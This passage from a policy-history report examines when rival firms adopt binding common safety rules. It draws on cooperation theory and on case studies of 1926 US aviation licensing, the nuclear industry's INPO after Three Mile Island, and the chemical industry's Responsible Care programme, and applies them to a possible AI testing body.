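None of this guarantees that anyone will create the body. Somebody has to organise it, and Keohane expects them to do so only if they would gain more than it costs them. Like Olson's lighthouse, a testing body could benefit the companies collectively by far more than it costs, but benefit no single company enough to justify organising it. Keohane warns that even a strongly desired institution may fail to appear for this reason. If the body does appear, it may still harm outsiders, as a cartel does.

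Members could also insure one another against accidents instead of trying to prevent them, as the International Energy Agency's member governments did when they agreed to share oil in an emergency. But Keohane notes that sharing losses makes little sense if a disaster is likely to hit every member equally. An AI accident that destroyed public trust in all developers would leave none of them able to compensate the others, so rules about conduct would be more useful.

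### Choosing a test and keeping to it

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, distinguishes two reasons for making joint decisions. One is a coordination problem, in which everyone wants to avoid a clash but disagrees about which arrangement to adopt. Once they have chosen one, nobody gains by departing from it. For example, a driver who runs a red light is in immediate danger even if no police officer is watching.

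In an enforcement problem, which Stein calls collaboration, a party gains by breaking the rules while others keep them. Members need a way to detect cheating and make one another comply, so Stein expects these agreements to produce more formal institutions. Sometimes only some parties are tempted to cheat, and the rules restrain them and reassure the others.

Agreeing on how to report test scores is mainly a coordination problem. If one developer publishes its model's score on the first attempt and another publishes the best of ten, customers can't compare the two scores. Once most developers publish first-attempt scores, a company that openly does something else makes its own scores less useful. Getting developers to run the test at all is an enforcement problem, because a company can save money and time by skipping it.

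Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that parties trying to cooperate usually face both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. There are nearly always several possible agreements, and the parties have to choose one before they can enforce it. Suppose two AI companies have each developed a cybersecurity test that works best with their own software. Both would rather share either test than have no common test, but each prefers its own. If they choose the first company's test, the second may be tempted to run it carelessly or to train its model on the questions.

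In Fearon's model, two parties hold out for their preferred deals until one gives way, and then each decides whether to comply. As in the repeated two-firm example, compliance is easier to sustain if they expect to interact for a long time. But a longer relationship also makes getting their preferred deal worth more, so both have more reason to hold out.

Suppose each company earns 1 a year if they use its own test, earns 0 if they use its rival's, and loses 5 a year whenever they are not cooperating. A company that secretly breaks the agreement earns 10 a year until its rival finds out, and then cooperation ends permanently. Fearon's formulas give these results:

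| Yearly rate at which companies discount future profits | Average time to agree | Longest delay in detecting cheating that the agreement can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2 months | About 10 months |
| 10% | 1 year | About 4 years |
| 5% | 2 years | About 8 years |

Patient companies can therefore sustain an agreement with much worse monitoring, but they take longer to reach it. The averages exclude disputes in which one company gives way at the start.

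Fearon does not expect a long stalemate in every case. His model allows only two deals, and he concedes that bargaining theory does not clearly predict what happens when the parties can compromise. The AI companies could pay an outsider to write a new test, or agree to run both competing tests, although that would cost more.

Developers should also agree sooner if the deal will not last long. Central banks that want to support a currency for a few weeks can't spend months arguing about how to do it. By this reasoning, AI developers have little to gain from a long dispute over a single test that new models will soon make obsolete. They would have more reason to argue over the rules of a permanent standards body, such as who chooses future tests.

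Fearon also explains why studies of negotiations can make enforcement look easier than it is. Governments that believe they could never detect cheating have little reason to bargain seriously. They may sign something vague for political purposes or not negotiate at all. Serious negotiations therefore tend to happen where enforcement already looks possible. A vague pledge by AI developers might likewise mean that they see no way to check on one another, even if they disagree about very little.

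### Certificates, reputations and the threat of a law

Research on industry self-regulation identifies more specific reasons for firms to join an agreement. These reasons lead to different predictions about which firms join and how strict the rules are.

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. Members pay for outside audits and receive a certificate that distinguishes them from other firms. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that joining improved American plants' compliance with government regulations. Governments use similar incentives. As Keohane notes, only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, although other countries may benefit when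 it stabilises exchange rates.

A company benefits from joining a club if the certificate is worth more to it than the cost of meeting the standard, so careful companies will usually join first. Suppose a certificate is worth 12 to each of three AI companies, and meeting the standard costs the careful one 4, the average one 10 and the careless one 18. Only the careless company stays out. If the club relaxed its rules and halved these costs, the careless company would join as long as the certificate was still worth more than 9. But if customers noticed the change and the certificate's value fell to 4, the careless company would still stay out and the average one would leave. A club therefore needs standards strict enough for customers to value its certificate, and audits to stop members from keeping the certificate without meeting those standards.

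Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett describe a different motive in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002). Firms that the public can't tell apart share a reputation that any of them can damage. They can respond by improving conduct across the industry or by helping the public distinguish good firms from bad ones.

If members try to improve the whole industry, the well-known firms with the most to lose should take the lead, and they most need to recruit careless firms. A club, by contrast, protects its certificate by keeping careless firms out. Industry-wide rules will also tend to be weaker than a club's, unless the leaders can force the other firms to accept strict ones. Careless firms may join for the good name and change very little, a possibility that researchers have examined closely in the chemical industry.

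Firms may also regulate themselves to prevent a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett note that campaigning for a law is expensive. If a law would be worth 30 to the public but a campaign for it would cost 10, the public would gain 20 overall. Firms can then make the campaign pointless by adopting voluntary rules worth slightly more than 20 to the public. If the campaign cost 25, rules worth slightly more than 5 would be enough.

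Voluntary rules are likely to be weaker than the law they are meant to prevent, and to become stricter as support for that law grows. The firms that the law would hurt most have the strongest reason to join, and they need to bring in enough of the industry to satisfy lawmakers. Both the firms and the law's supporters can gain, because neither has to pay for a political campaign over it.

Maxwell and his co-authors used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that American firms reduced their toxic releases more where membership was higher. This supports their model, but people who join conservation groups may also complain to local factories or avoid their products, so the firms could have been responding to that pressure rather than to a possible law.

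### Six conditions for a binding agreement

These arguments and the theory of free riding suggest six conditions that should make rivals more likely to adopt strict common rules and keep to them.

| Condition | Why it should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Each firm gains when its rivals prevent accidents | The firms most exposed to rivals' accidents are no keener to join than the rest |
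| Few parties | Each firm gets a large share of the benefit and can watch the others | Hundreds of small firms keep strict rules without a large firm or a government to organise them |
| Checkable conduct | Firms can respond to cheating | Members follow expensive rules for years although nobody can check |
| Exclusive benefits or penalties | Firms lose something by staying out or cheating | Most firms join and comply although outsiders get the same benefits and face no penalty |
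| Bearable cost | Each member has to gain more than it pays | Firms accept rules that cost more than they expected to lose without them |
| Threat of law | Voluntary rules may prevent stricter ones | Firms adopt strict rules when no government is considering any, or keep them unchanged long after the threat has passed |

If an industry met all six conditions and still had no common rules, the list would probably be missing something important.

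Some of the conditions are harder to test than others. Aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and DNA synthesis all involve some shared loss, so it is more useful to compare more and less exposed firms within each industry. Checkable conduct is hard to test because if nobody could see whether members were complying, historians may not be able to find out either. Internal records disclosed in later lawsuits can sometimes help.

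Saying that firms accepted a rule because its burden was bearable explains nothing if the only evidence that it was bearable is that they accepted it. The burden has to be estimated independently of their decision, for example as the share of revenue that compliance would take or the number of weeks it would delay a release.

The threat of a law puts pressure on firms only if they would rather avoid the law. In the two-firm example, a law requiring both companies to test would leave both better off, so they might welcome it, as American aviation leaders welcomed the 1926 law. A company that expects a law soon may also see little point in paying for a voluntary scheme in the meantime.

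### Reading causes from effects

The standard objection to functional accounts is that they treat an institution's effects as its causes. A certification body may give its members useful information, but they may have founded it to keep small competitors out of the market. Keohane himself notes that private property helps people coordinate, but that this does not refute the view of Marx and Rousseau that its inventors wanted to exploit others. An institution's usefulness also does not show that a different one would have worked less well.

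His main reply is that people can create an institution because they expect it to be useful. Governments set up the International Energy Agency, for example, because they expected it to make their oil supplies more secure. A functional explanation therefore needs evidence of what the founders expected at the time. Private letters and minutes are better evidence than speeches, because a company that wants to exclude its competitors has good reason to talk about safety in public.

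Keohane considers another possible defence, that useless institutions disappear as unprofitable firms do. He rejects it for world politics because states rarely disappear. The defence is not much stronger for industry bodies. Companies can go bankrupt, but a weak standards body may survive for decades if it has no competitor and its members like its low fees.

Functional accounts are easier to test when researchers include cases in which firms needed an institution but did not create one. Fearon recommends following a whole area of policy over time instead of looking only at negotiations and completed agreements. Researchers can then use the years without an agreement to check whether need alone was enough to produce one. American nuclear utilities, for instance, could already damage one another's reputations before 1979, but they created their inspectorate only after Three Mile Island. Their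 shared interest in safety can't explain the timing unless the accident changed how they saw the risk. The accident also made stricter government regulation more likely, which could explain the timing too.

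## Aircraft licensing in the United States, 1926

American aircraft makers and airlines were asking for federal safety rules by 1921, but Congress did not pass any until 1926. Few industries have campaigned for a regulator that could stop them from operating. The five-year delay makes aviation a useful test of the functional account.

### Flying before the law

After the First World War, the US government sold thousands of surplus military aircraft cheaply. Many of the buyers were former army pilots, who toured the country as "barnstormers", performing stunts and selling rides. *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011) describes how they flew without licences, inspections or regular maintenance. Their crashes killed passengers and sometimes spectators, and by the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses.

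Even President Warren Harding could not stop a reckless pilot from disrupting his outdoor speech. Herbert Fahy, a local flyer, ignored requests to stay away and circled over the crowd, drowning Harding out. Two weeks later the same plane crashed, killing Fahy's passenger, according to the University of Kansas' *‘Sovereign Skies’ details America’s battle to enact civil aviation policy* (2021).

Time's *Dangerous Gypsies* reports 1922 figures from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association, which counted about 1,200 civilian aircraft. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured 7 people. Itinerant pilots had 122 accidents, which injured 100. That is about 2 accidents for every 100 company aircraft and 20 for every 100 itinerant aircraft. But the association had an interest in making its members look safe, and it did not adjust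 its figures for how far each group flew.

The government's own air mail service was reliable, but flying for it was very dangerous. Hays (1955), in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays*, recalls that in July and August 1921, when he was Postmaster General, the service had a 98% performance record and no fatalities. But Johnson reports that a sixth of the air mail pilots died on duty in 1920, and that only eight of the first forty were still alive eight years later.

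These figures count deaths per pilot rather than accidents per aircraft, so they can't be used to compare the safety of a mile in a mail plane with that of a mile with a barnstormer. Mail pilots also flew at night and in bad weather. Still, so many deaths in an organised service suggest that the industry was a little too quick to blame the itinerants.

### Why firms wanted a licence

Careful operators had trouble proving they were careful. Time complained that the public apparently assumed every machine was airworthy and every pilot skilled, while Johnson finds that most Americans saw flying as dangerous entertainment. Either way, customers couldn't tell good operators from bad ones, as in Keohane's used-car market, and a federal licence was a possible solution.

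Regular airlines had a safety record they could advertise. Time's *A Safety Code* reports that British and Dutch airlines had averaged one passenger death for every 2,663,000 passenger miles over three years. At that rate, a passenger's risk of death on a 200-mile flight was about 1 in 13,000.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, took up the industry's cause. In July 1921 he invited aircraft makers, engineers and insurers to a meeting in Washington. In his notes for the meeting, he called for inspections and pilot licences, partly to stop civil aviation from "getting into bad repute". That December he wrote that aviation was the only industry that wanted the federal government to regulate it. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs considers this claim not quite accurate.

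The firms also had more specific reasons:

- **Insurance.** Downs lists the lack of liability insurance among the airlines' main problems. A licence would give insurers a cheap way to identify neglected aircraft, although their presence at Hoover's meeting is only weak evidence that they would have offered cover in return.
- **Capital.** Makers rarely received an order for more than nine aircraft, and Boeing was building its planes in a barn. Investors had little reason to finance a factory when nobody knew what rules its products would have to meet.
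- **Conflicting rules.** According to Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, states and towns had begun to regulate aircraft as early as 1908. The government's aeronautical research committee warned in 1921 that conflicting state laws would hold the industry back. An airline that crossed five states did not want five sets of rules.
- **Cheap competitors.** Surplus planes undercut new ones, and their crashes frightened customers away from both.

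The last reason raises the suspicion that the makers cared more about excluding competitors than about safety. Their association had already asked Congress for protection against cheap British war surplus and failed to get it, according to *An Industry Worth Protecting?* (2022). But the licensing rules would have been a poor substitute for that protection. Older aircraft could qualify by passing an inspection and a flight test, and the supply of American surplus was already running out by 1925.

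Licensing also came with public spending on beacons and emergency landing fields, which the airlines wanted very much. Hoover argued that no private company would pay to light an air route because its competitors could then use the route for free, which is almost exactly Olson's lighthouse problem.

The industry tried to agree on standards without a law. Engineers, government scientists and representatives of the main aviation interests wrote an Aeronautical Safety Code, which *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* describes as a statement of best practice. Its subjects included traffic rules and pilots' qualifications. Careful companies could follow the code but could not make barnstormers follow it, and a barnstormer's next crash would still drive away their customers.

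### Five years of failed bills

Members of both parties introduced aviation bills in the early 1920s. The public was not demanding a law, the industry's lobbyists often disagreed with one another, and Downs adds that Hoover mishandled the drafting of one important bill and alienated influential congressmen. The bills also had opponents, who objected on several grounds:

- Defenders of states' rights feared that Washington would take over powers that belonged to the states. Some governors and local officials wanted to license pilots themselves.
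- Progressives suspected an "aviation trust". Investigators were still asking what the government had got for its wartime spending on aircraft, and Congressman John Nelson of Wisconsin claimed that a trust was behind Hoover's plans.
- Allies of General Billy Mitchell, who campaigned for an independent air force, wanted one department to control both civil and military flying.
- Other congressmen worried about the cost of building airports, the power of the Secretary of Commerce, or landowners' rights to the air above their property.

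Much of this was a dispute about who should regulate flying. In Fearon's terms, it was a bargaining problem, and it delayed the law even though many of those involved wanted some regulation.

Congress gave the aviation industry a source of income before regulating it. The Air Mail Act of February 1925, often called the Kelly Act, allowed the Post Office to hire private companies to carry mail by air. Paul Henderson, a Post Office official, had already attracted more than 2,000 inquiries from would-be carriers, and Henry Ford was also interested. But the Act contained no safety rules, so private companies would carry the government's mail in uninspected aircraft. Downs thinks this made some form of federal regulation inevitable.

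After a navy airship crashed in September 1925 and a navy seaplane went missing, Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. President Calvin Coolidge had him court-martialled, but also needed to respond to his proposals, which a House committee seemed likely to support. Coolidge asked Dwight Morrow, a banker and old college friend, to lead an inquiry into aviation.

The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses and reported before the end of the year. It rejected the idea of a single aviation department and recommended a bureau of air navigation within the Department of Commerce. Coolidge told congressional leaders he wanted a law that carried out the report and went no further.

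The Senate passed a short bill in December 1925, and the House passed a stronger one in April 1926. The bills differed on flights within a single state. The compromise limited federal licensing to interstate and international aviation but required everyone using the federal airways to follow the same traffic rules. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May.

### What the government licensed

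The first regulator was William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former military flying instructor who had written much of the House bill. His rules took effect on 31 December 1926.

| Document | Who needed it | What the government checked |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot licence | Anyone flying a licensed aircraft | Health, a written test and a flight test, plus solo flying hours for commercial pilots |
| Aircraft licence | Owners who used an aircraft for interstate business, including carrying mail | Structure, engine, equipment and performance in the air |
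| Type certificate | Nobody, but makers of many identical aircraft could apply | Drawings, strength calculations and one finished aircraft |

Mechanics who repaired commercial aircraft needed licences too. Private aircraft flown for pleasure did not, although they had to display an identification mark.

The Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) set tests whose results an inspector could measure. An aircraft that was heavy for its engine and wings had to take off within 1,000 feet, climb at least 250 feet in the next minute, and stop within 1,000 feet of touching down, all with a full load. A new type of engine had to run for 50 hours on a test bench, including at least 5 at full throttle.

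Type certificates made licensing easier for makers. Once the department had approved a design, each further aircraft only had to match it and pass a flight test. Without a certificate, anyone who wanted to license an aircraft built after 1 July 1927 had to submit drawings and calculations for that individual aircraft. The department kept makers' designs confidential, so a company could submit to inspection without revealing them to rivals.

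Federal inspectors examined the aircraft, and doctors chosen by the department's medical director examined the pilots. The first official inspection took place on 7 December 1926, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration. MacCracken offered the first pilot licence to Orville Wright, who declined because he no longer flew and did not think he needed a licence to prove he had been first. MacCracken took the licence himself in April 1927.

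An owner whose aircraft failed could not lawfully use it for interstate business and faced a $500 civil penalty for doing so. The House bill had included criminal penalties, but the final Act did not. Existing operators who applied by 1 May 1927 could continue operating as before until July while the department considered their applications.

The law did not, however, require a federal licence for barnstormers who sold rides in only one state, so the worst operators could avoid the rules by not crossing state lines.

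### How the mail made compliance pay

For a mail carrier, losing the right to fly was much worse than the $500 fine. Airmail postage was ten cents an ounce, or $1.60 a pound, and under the 1925 terms the carrier could receive 80% of it, or $1.28 a pound. At that rate, about 390 pounds of mail earned $500, and one of the original mail planes could carry that much in two trips. A carrier that flew every day would lose far more than $500 if an inspector grounded its aircraft for a month.

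The contracts were thus a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, and taxpayers and people who posted letters paid for them. Carriers also had little to gain by skimping on safety because, as Johnson notes, airlines barely competed with one another in the early 1920s. In the two-firm example, this would make g, the business won by skipping tests, close to zero.

It is harder to tell whether licences attracted passengers. RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020) records that Western Air Express began carrying mail in April 1926 and passengers on 23 May, three days after Coolidge signed the Act. It therefore had mail income but no federal licence when it started carrying passengers. In May 1927, Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris, and shares in American aviation companies rose. Any confidence that came from the new licences is difficult to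 separate from the excitement about Lindbergh. In the 1930s, magazines were still warning readers about the dangers of flying.

The mail contracts also gave critics of an aviation trust a better argument than they had in 1925. In 1930 MacCracken, by then back in private practice, chaired meetings where the Post Office and the large airlines discussed who should get new routes. Most of the contracts went to three companies, and smaller operators complained of favouritism. The government cancelled the contracts in 1934. The scandal was about the award of routes, not safety licences, but it shows how a government that helps an industry organise may also help its largest firms.

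### Why 1926?

The functional account explains well why the firms wanted licensing: they needed to reassure customers, replace conflicting state rules and restrain operators who damaged everyone's reputation. But these needs already existed in 1921, when more than fifty executives and pilots petitioned the president for federal leadership, so need alone cannot explain why the firms had to wait until 1926.

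Regulation came when it did partly because the need for it grew. After the Kelly Act passed, airlines had income to protect and the government had its own mail to worry about. A supporter of the functional account could reasonably say that regulation arrived soon after it became valuable enough. However, the Kelly Act was itself a political decision, and it did not settle whether the states, the Department of Commerce or a new aviation department should regulate aviation.

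Coolidge had shown little interest in aviation until Mitchell's campaign raised the prospect of a large and expensive new department. It took his fear of that outcome to settle the question. The historian Nick Komons, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, credits the Act largely to Coolidge's political skill. Johnson gives more of the credit to Hoover, but Hoover had been arguing for regulation since 1921, so his support doesn't explain why the Act passed in 1926 either.

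Seyer offers an international explanation for the American rules. The United States stayed out of the 1919 convention on air navigation because the convention was linked to the League of Nations, but pilots flying to and from Canada needed compatible rules. He calls the resulting influence "techno-regulatory peer pressure". It helps to explain what the American rules contained, but it explains less about why Congress waited seven years to adopt them.

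Four of the six conditions held fairly clearly. One firm's crashes hurt the others, inspectors could check aircraft and pilots, unlicensed carriers would lose their mail income, and type certificates and public beacons made the cost bearable. There were few manufacturers but hundreds of itinerant flyers, so the condition that there be few parties failed where it mattered most. The threat of law worked differently than the theory predicts, because the firms feared a patchwork of state laws and asked for a federal law to replace it.

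## Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed American nuclear plants and could close any of them when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened on 28 March 1979. That December, the utilities that owned the plants founded a private inspectorate as well, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it today.

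### Why they all joined

In 1979, equipment failures, design problems and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor's core to melt at Three Mile Island. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Still, the reaction to the accident kept the nuclear industry from expanding for three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for oil companies. That probably overstates the effect, since utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident.

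INPO's chairman, William Lee, told the NRC in March 1980 how the institute began. According to the transcript, the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), he and others had realised in April and May 1979 that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. Until then, they had assumed that a plant was safe if it complied with regulations. The president's commission of inquiry recommended in October 1979 that the industry police itself, so the utilities had the idea before the inquiry reported, although they knew it was under way and might lead to stricter regulation.

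By the time Lee spoke, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had paid their first fees, and none had refused. Each company paid about $39,000 a point, with one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. A utility with two reactors on one site paid about $117,000. The president had urged the state agencies that set electricity prices to let utilities recover safety spending promptly, so customers would bear much of the cost.

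### Paying for one another's accidents

The utilities already shared some liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies owe the public after an accident. Since 1975 it has also required operators to share the bill if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. At the time of Three Mile Island, each operator could owe up to $5 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant. Insurers settled the public's claims from Three Mile Island without requiring the other operators to pay, but Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988.

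The utilities then added a second financial tie by creating Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, to help them buy replacement electricity after an accident. Under the 1980 plan, payments would begin after six months, at $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. The premium was about $1.7 million a year per reactor, but members might have to pay more after an accident. An INPO representative told the NRC that this was why he wanted his colleagues to be "just as good as I am".

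INPO's founders had wanted to make its approval a condition of this insurance, but their lawyers warned of antitrust problems, which the planned AI standards body may also face. The National Commission reported that by 2011 NEIL nonetheless required its members either to belong to INPO or to prove that they had equivalent oversight, and that none had ever tried the second option. NEIL also charged less to insure plants with high INPO ratings. The chemical industry's voluntary code had no comparable penalty.

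### Inspections and grades

INPO's first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He planned to send six to eight people to each plant for a week or two. By 2011 a typical team had about 20 members and spent five or six weeks on each evaluation, including two at the plant. About a third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that evaluation only. The teams examined maintenance, training and management, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

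The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each site every two years and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Between 10% and 15% of sites received a 3 or 4, and about 40% received a 1. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the top group, in front of everyone else.

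Chief executives learned much more about one another's plants from the grades than the public could. Wilkinson had expected to publish INPO's findings, and Lee said in 1980 that every utility he had spoken to would do so. But GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that INPO gave its evaluations only to members and NEIL. The NRC's inspectors had to read them but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO argued that publication would make staff less candid and utilities more defensive.

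Staff would probably say less if they expected their words to appear in a newspaper. But the secrecy also kept safety information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

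### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric operated, was the hardest early test of whether INPO could discipline a member. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the case in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors. Austin (1988), the company's chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive that they were worried about supervision and the plant's "culture". A year later, they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress. In late 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4 because some areas had improved.

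Philadelphia Electric then hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers found serious misconduct and reported it to the company's managers. When nothing changed, they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The NRC (1988) later testified that sleeping on duty had been pervasive in the control room and that supervisors had known about it. In the company's interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

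INPO had correctly identified poor management more than two years before the shutdown, but could not make the company fix it. The National Commission describes a grade 5 as triggering a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. The commission also says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order, whereas Pate attributed the order to the reports of sleeping operators. NEIL was entitled to see INPO's evaluations throughout, but Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer.

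The NRC's shutdown order cost Philadelphia Electric far more than its earlier penalties. The company had paid $485,000 in civil penalties for Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost about $250 million, more than 500 times as much. The NRC did not vote to let the plant restart until April 1989.

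The closure also gave INPO more power, because the company now needed a recovery plan that the NRC would accept. In August 1987 INPO told a committee of the company's directors that the proposed plan might satisfy the NRC, but that improvements would probably not last without changes at headquarters. In September INPO again rated the plant 5. When the company refused to show INPO its internal interviews, Pate insisted, and the company eventually agreed.

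In his January 1988 letter, Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters had. He wanted the letter to go to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Several top executives later lost their jobs, and the case gave INPO a reputation for real power over its members.

*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees based on well over a hundred interviews, presents the industry's transformation as a surprising success of self-regulation. Peach Bottom supports this view only if self-regulation includes a public regulator that can close a plant. However, the NRC had also been slow. Its officials had criticised the plant's management since at least mid-1986 but acted decisively only after the contractors came forward.

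### Did nuclear plants become safer?

By most measures, nuclear plants' performance improved. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s and a sixfold fall in what it calls collective radiation accident rates. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects on the nuclear fleet and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

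It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. After Three Mile Island the industry also changed its emergency planning, control-room design and radiation protection, often because the NRC required it. Utilities also had a financial motive to improve, since INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

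From 1982, the NRC did fewer special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar but more comprehensive evaluations. In 1991, GAO nevertheless found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of its own inspections.

Neither organisation caught everything. In 2002, after years of inspections by both, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor vessel's lid. Sleeping on duty also recurred at Peach Bottom, this time among security guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* says that managers again tolerated it and that the NRC responded with only a mild finding in 2008.

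### Utilities without rivals

The main difference between these utilities and AI developers is that most utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO. A utility that cut its safety spending could not take its neighbour's customers. If the companies in the two-firm example were also monopolies, neither would win business by skipping tests. If their customers also paid 80% of the cost of testing, each company would pay only 2 to avoid an expected loss of 6, so it would test regardless of what the other did.

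Philadelphia Electric launched two improvement programmes at Peach Bottom and paid outside engineers to watch its operators, but its senior managers would not accept that they were part of the problem. The company had not neglected the plant to get ahead of a competitor. INPO was good at diagnosing management failures like this one, but a similar body for AI would also have to stop companies from profiting by breaking the rules.

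Competition may matter less if the shared loss is large enough. In the two-firm example, both companies test without an agreement once the expected loss is high enough. But companies act on their own estimates of the loss, and Philadelphia Electric neglected Peach Bottom even after Three Mile Island had shown the industry how large the loss from an accident could be.

Many states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s, and the utilities stayed in INPO. This is only weak evidence that such a body can survive competition, because a nuclear plant in these markets can usually sell all the power it produces and would gain few customers by cutting corners on safety.

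Commercial reactor start-ups are a closer comparison with AI developers. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. INPO warned that the whole industry would be at risk if some companies stayed out. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, replied that it was too early to commit, partly because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. This hesitation may not last, since many start-ups still have only designs, and another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. But it suggests that a shared reputation is not always enough to persuade new companies to join when they have investors to satisfy.

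Mutual insurance might give AI developers a stronger reason to watch one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few leading developers against catastrophic losses. Members of a mutual would help pay for one another's accidents, so they would want the insurer to inspect everyone carefully. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that developers would form such an insurer unless the law required them to buy cover.

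The nuclear example supports that doubt. NEIL mainly covers losses that utilities would otherwise bear themselves, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. A pool of AI developers would also be small. A loss of $12 billion would cost each of 12 equal members $1 billion, compared with less than $200 million for each of 64. And if the law required insurance, an insurer that refused to cover a developer would in effect deny it a licence.

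Of the six conditions for a binding agreement, shared loss and bearable cost held most clearly for the nuclear utilities. Exclusive benefits and penalties were also present, especially once NEIL tied its insurance to INPO membership. INPO could only partly check conduct. It recognised bad management at Peach Bottom but did not discover that operators were sleeping. The condition that there be few parties held less well than it would for frontier AI developers, because 64 companies were eligible.

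Throughout INPO's history, the NRC could close plants and might have introduced stricter rules, so INPO's long survival can't show whether companies would keep strict standards without a regulator behind them. Better evidence may come soon. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and that its chair justifies this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

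## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is a code of safety and environmental practice that chemical trade associations adopted in the 1980s. An insurer and a federal regulator backed INPO, but the American version of Responsible Care had no compulsory outside checks for its first 15 years. Responsible Care's effects are easier to measure than INPO's because researchers can compare members with non-members. Many chemical companies never joined, and American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government.

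### From Bhopal to a code

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) calls it the deadliest industrial accident on record. A later leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia made it harder for American companies to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

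The disaster also hurt Union Carbide's competitors. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. Dave Buzelli, then a vice-president of Dow Chemical, recalled learning that however well a company performed, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Bhopal can't account for all of that, since the decline covers the whole decade. Industry polls also found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

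Companies also expected new laws. In 1986 Congress required plants to disclose their toxic emissions, and stricter rules seemed likely to follow. The political scientist Michael Givel studied formerly confidential documents from the American trade association and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite his work as the case against the programme in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their 2013 study. Internal documents are good evidence of what the programme's founders wanted, though a company that hopes to avoid a law may also want fewer accidents.

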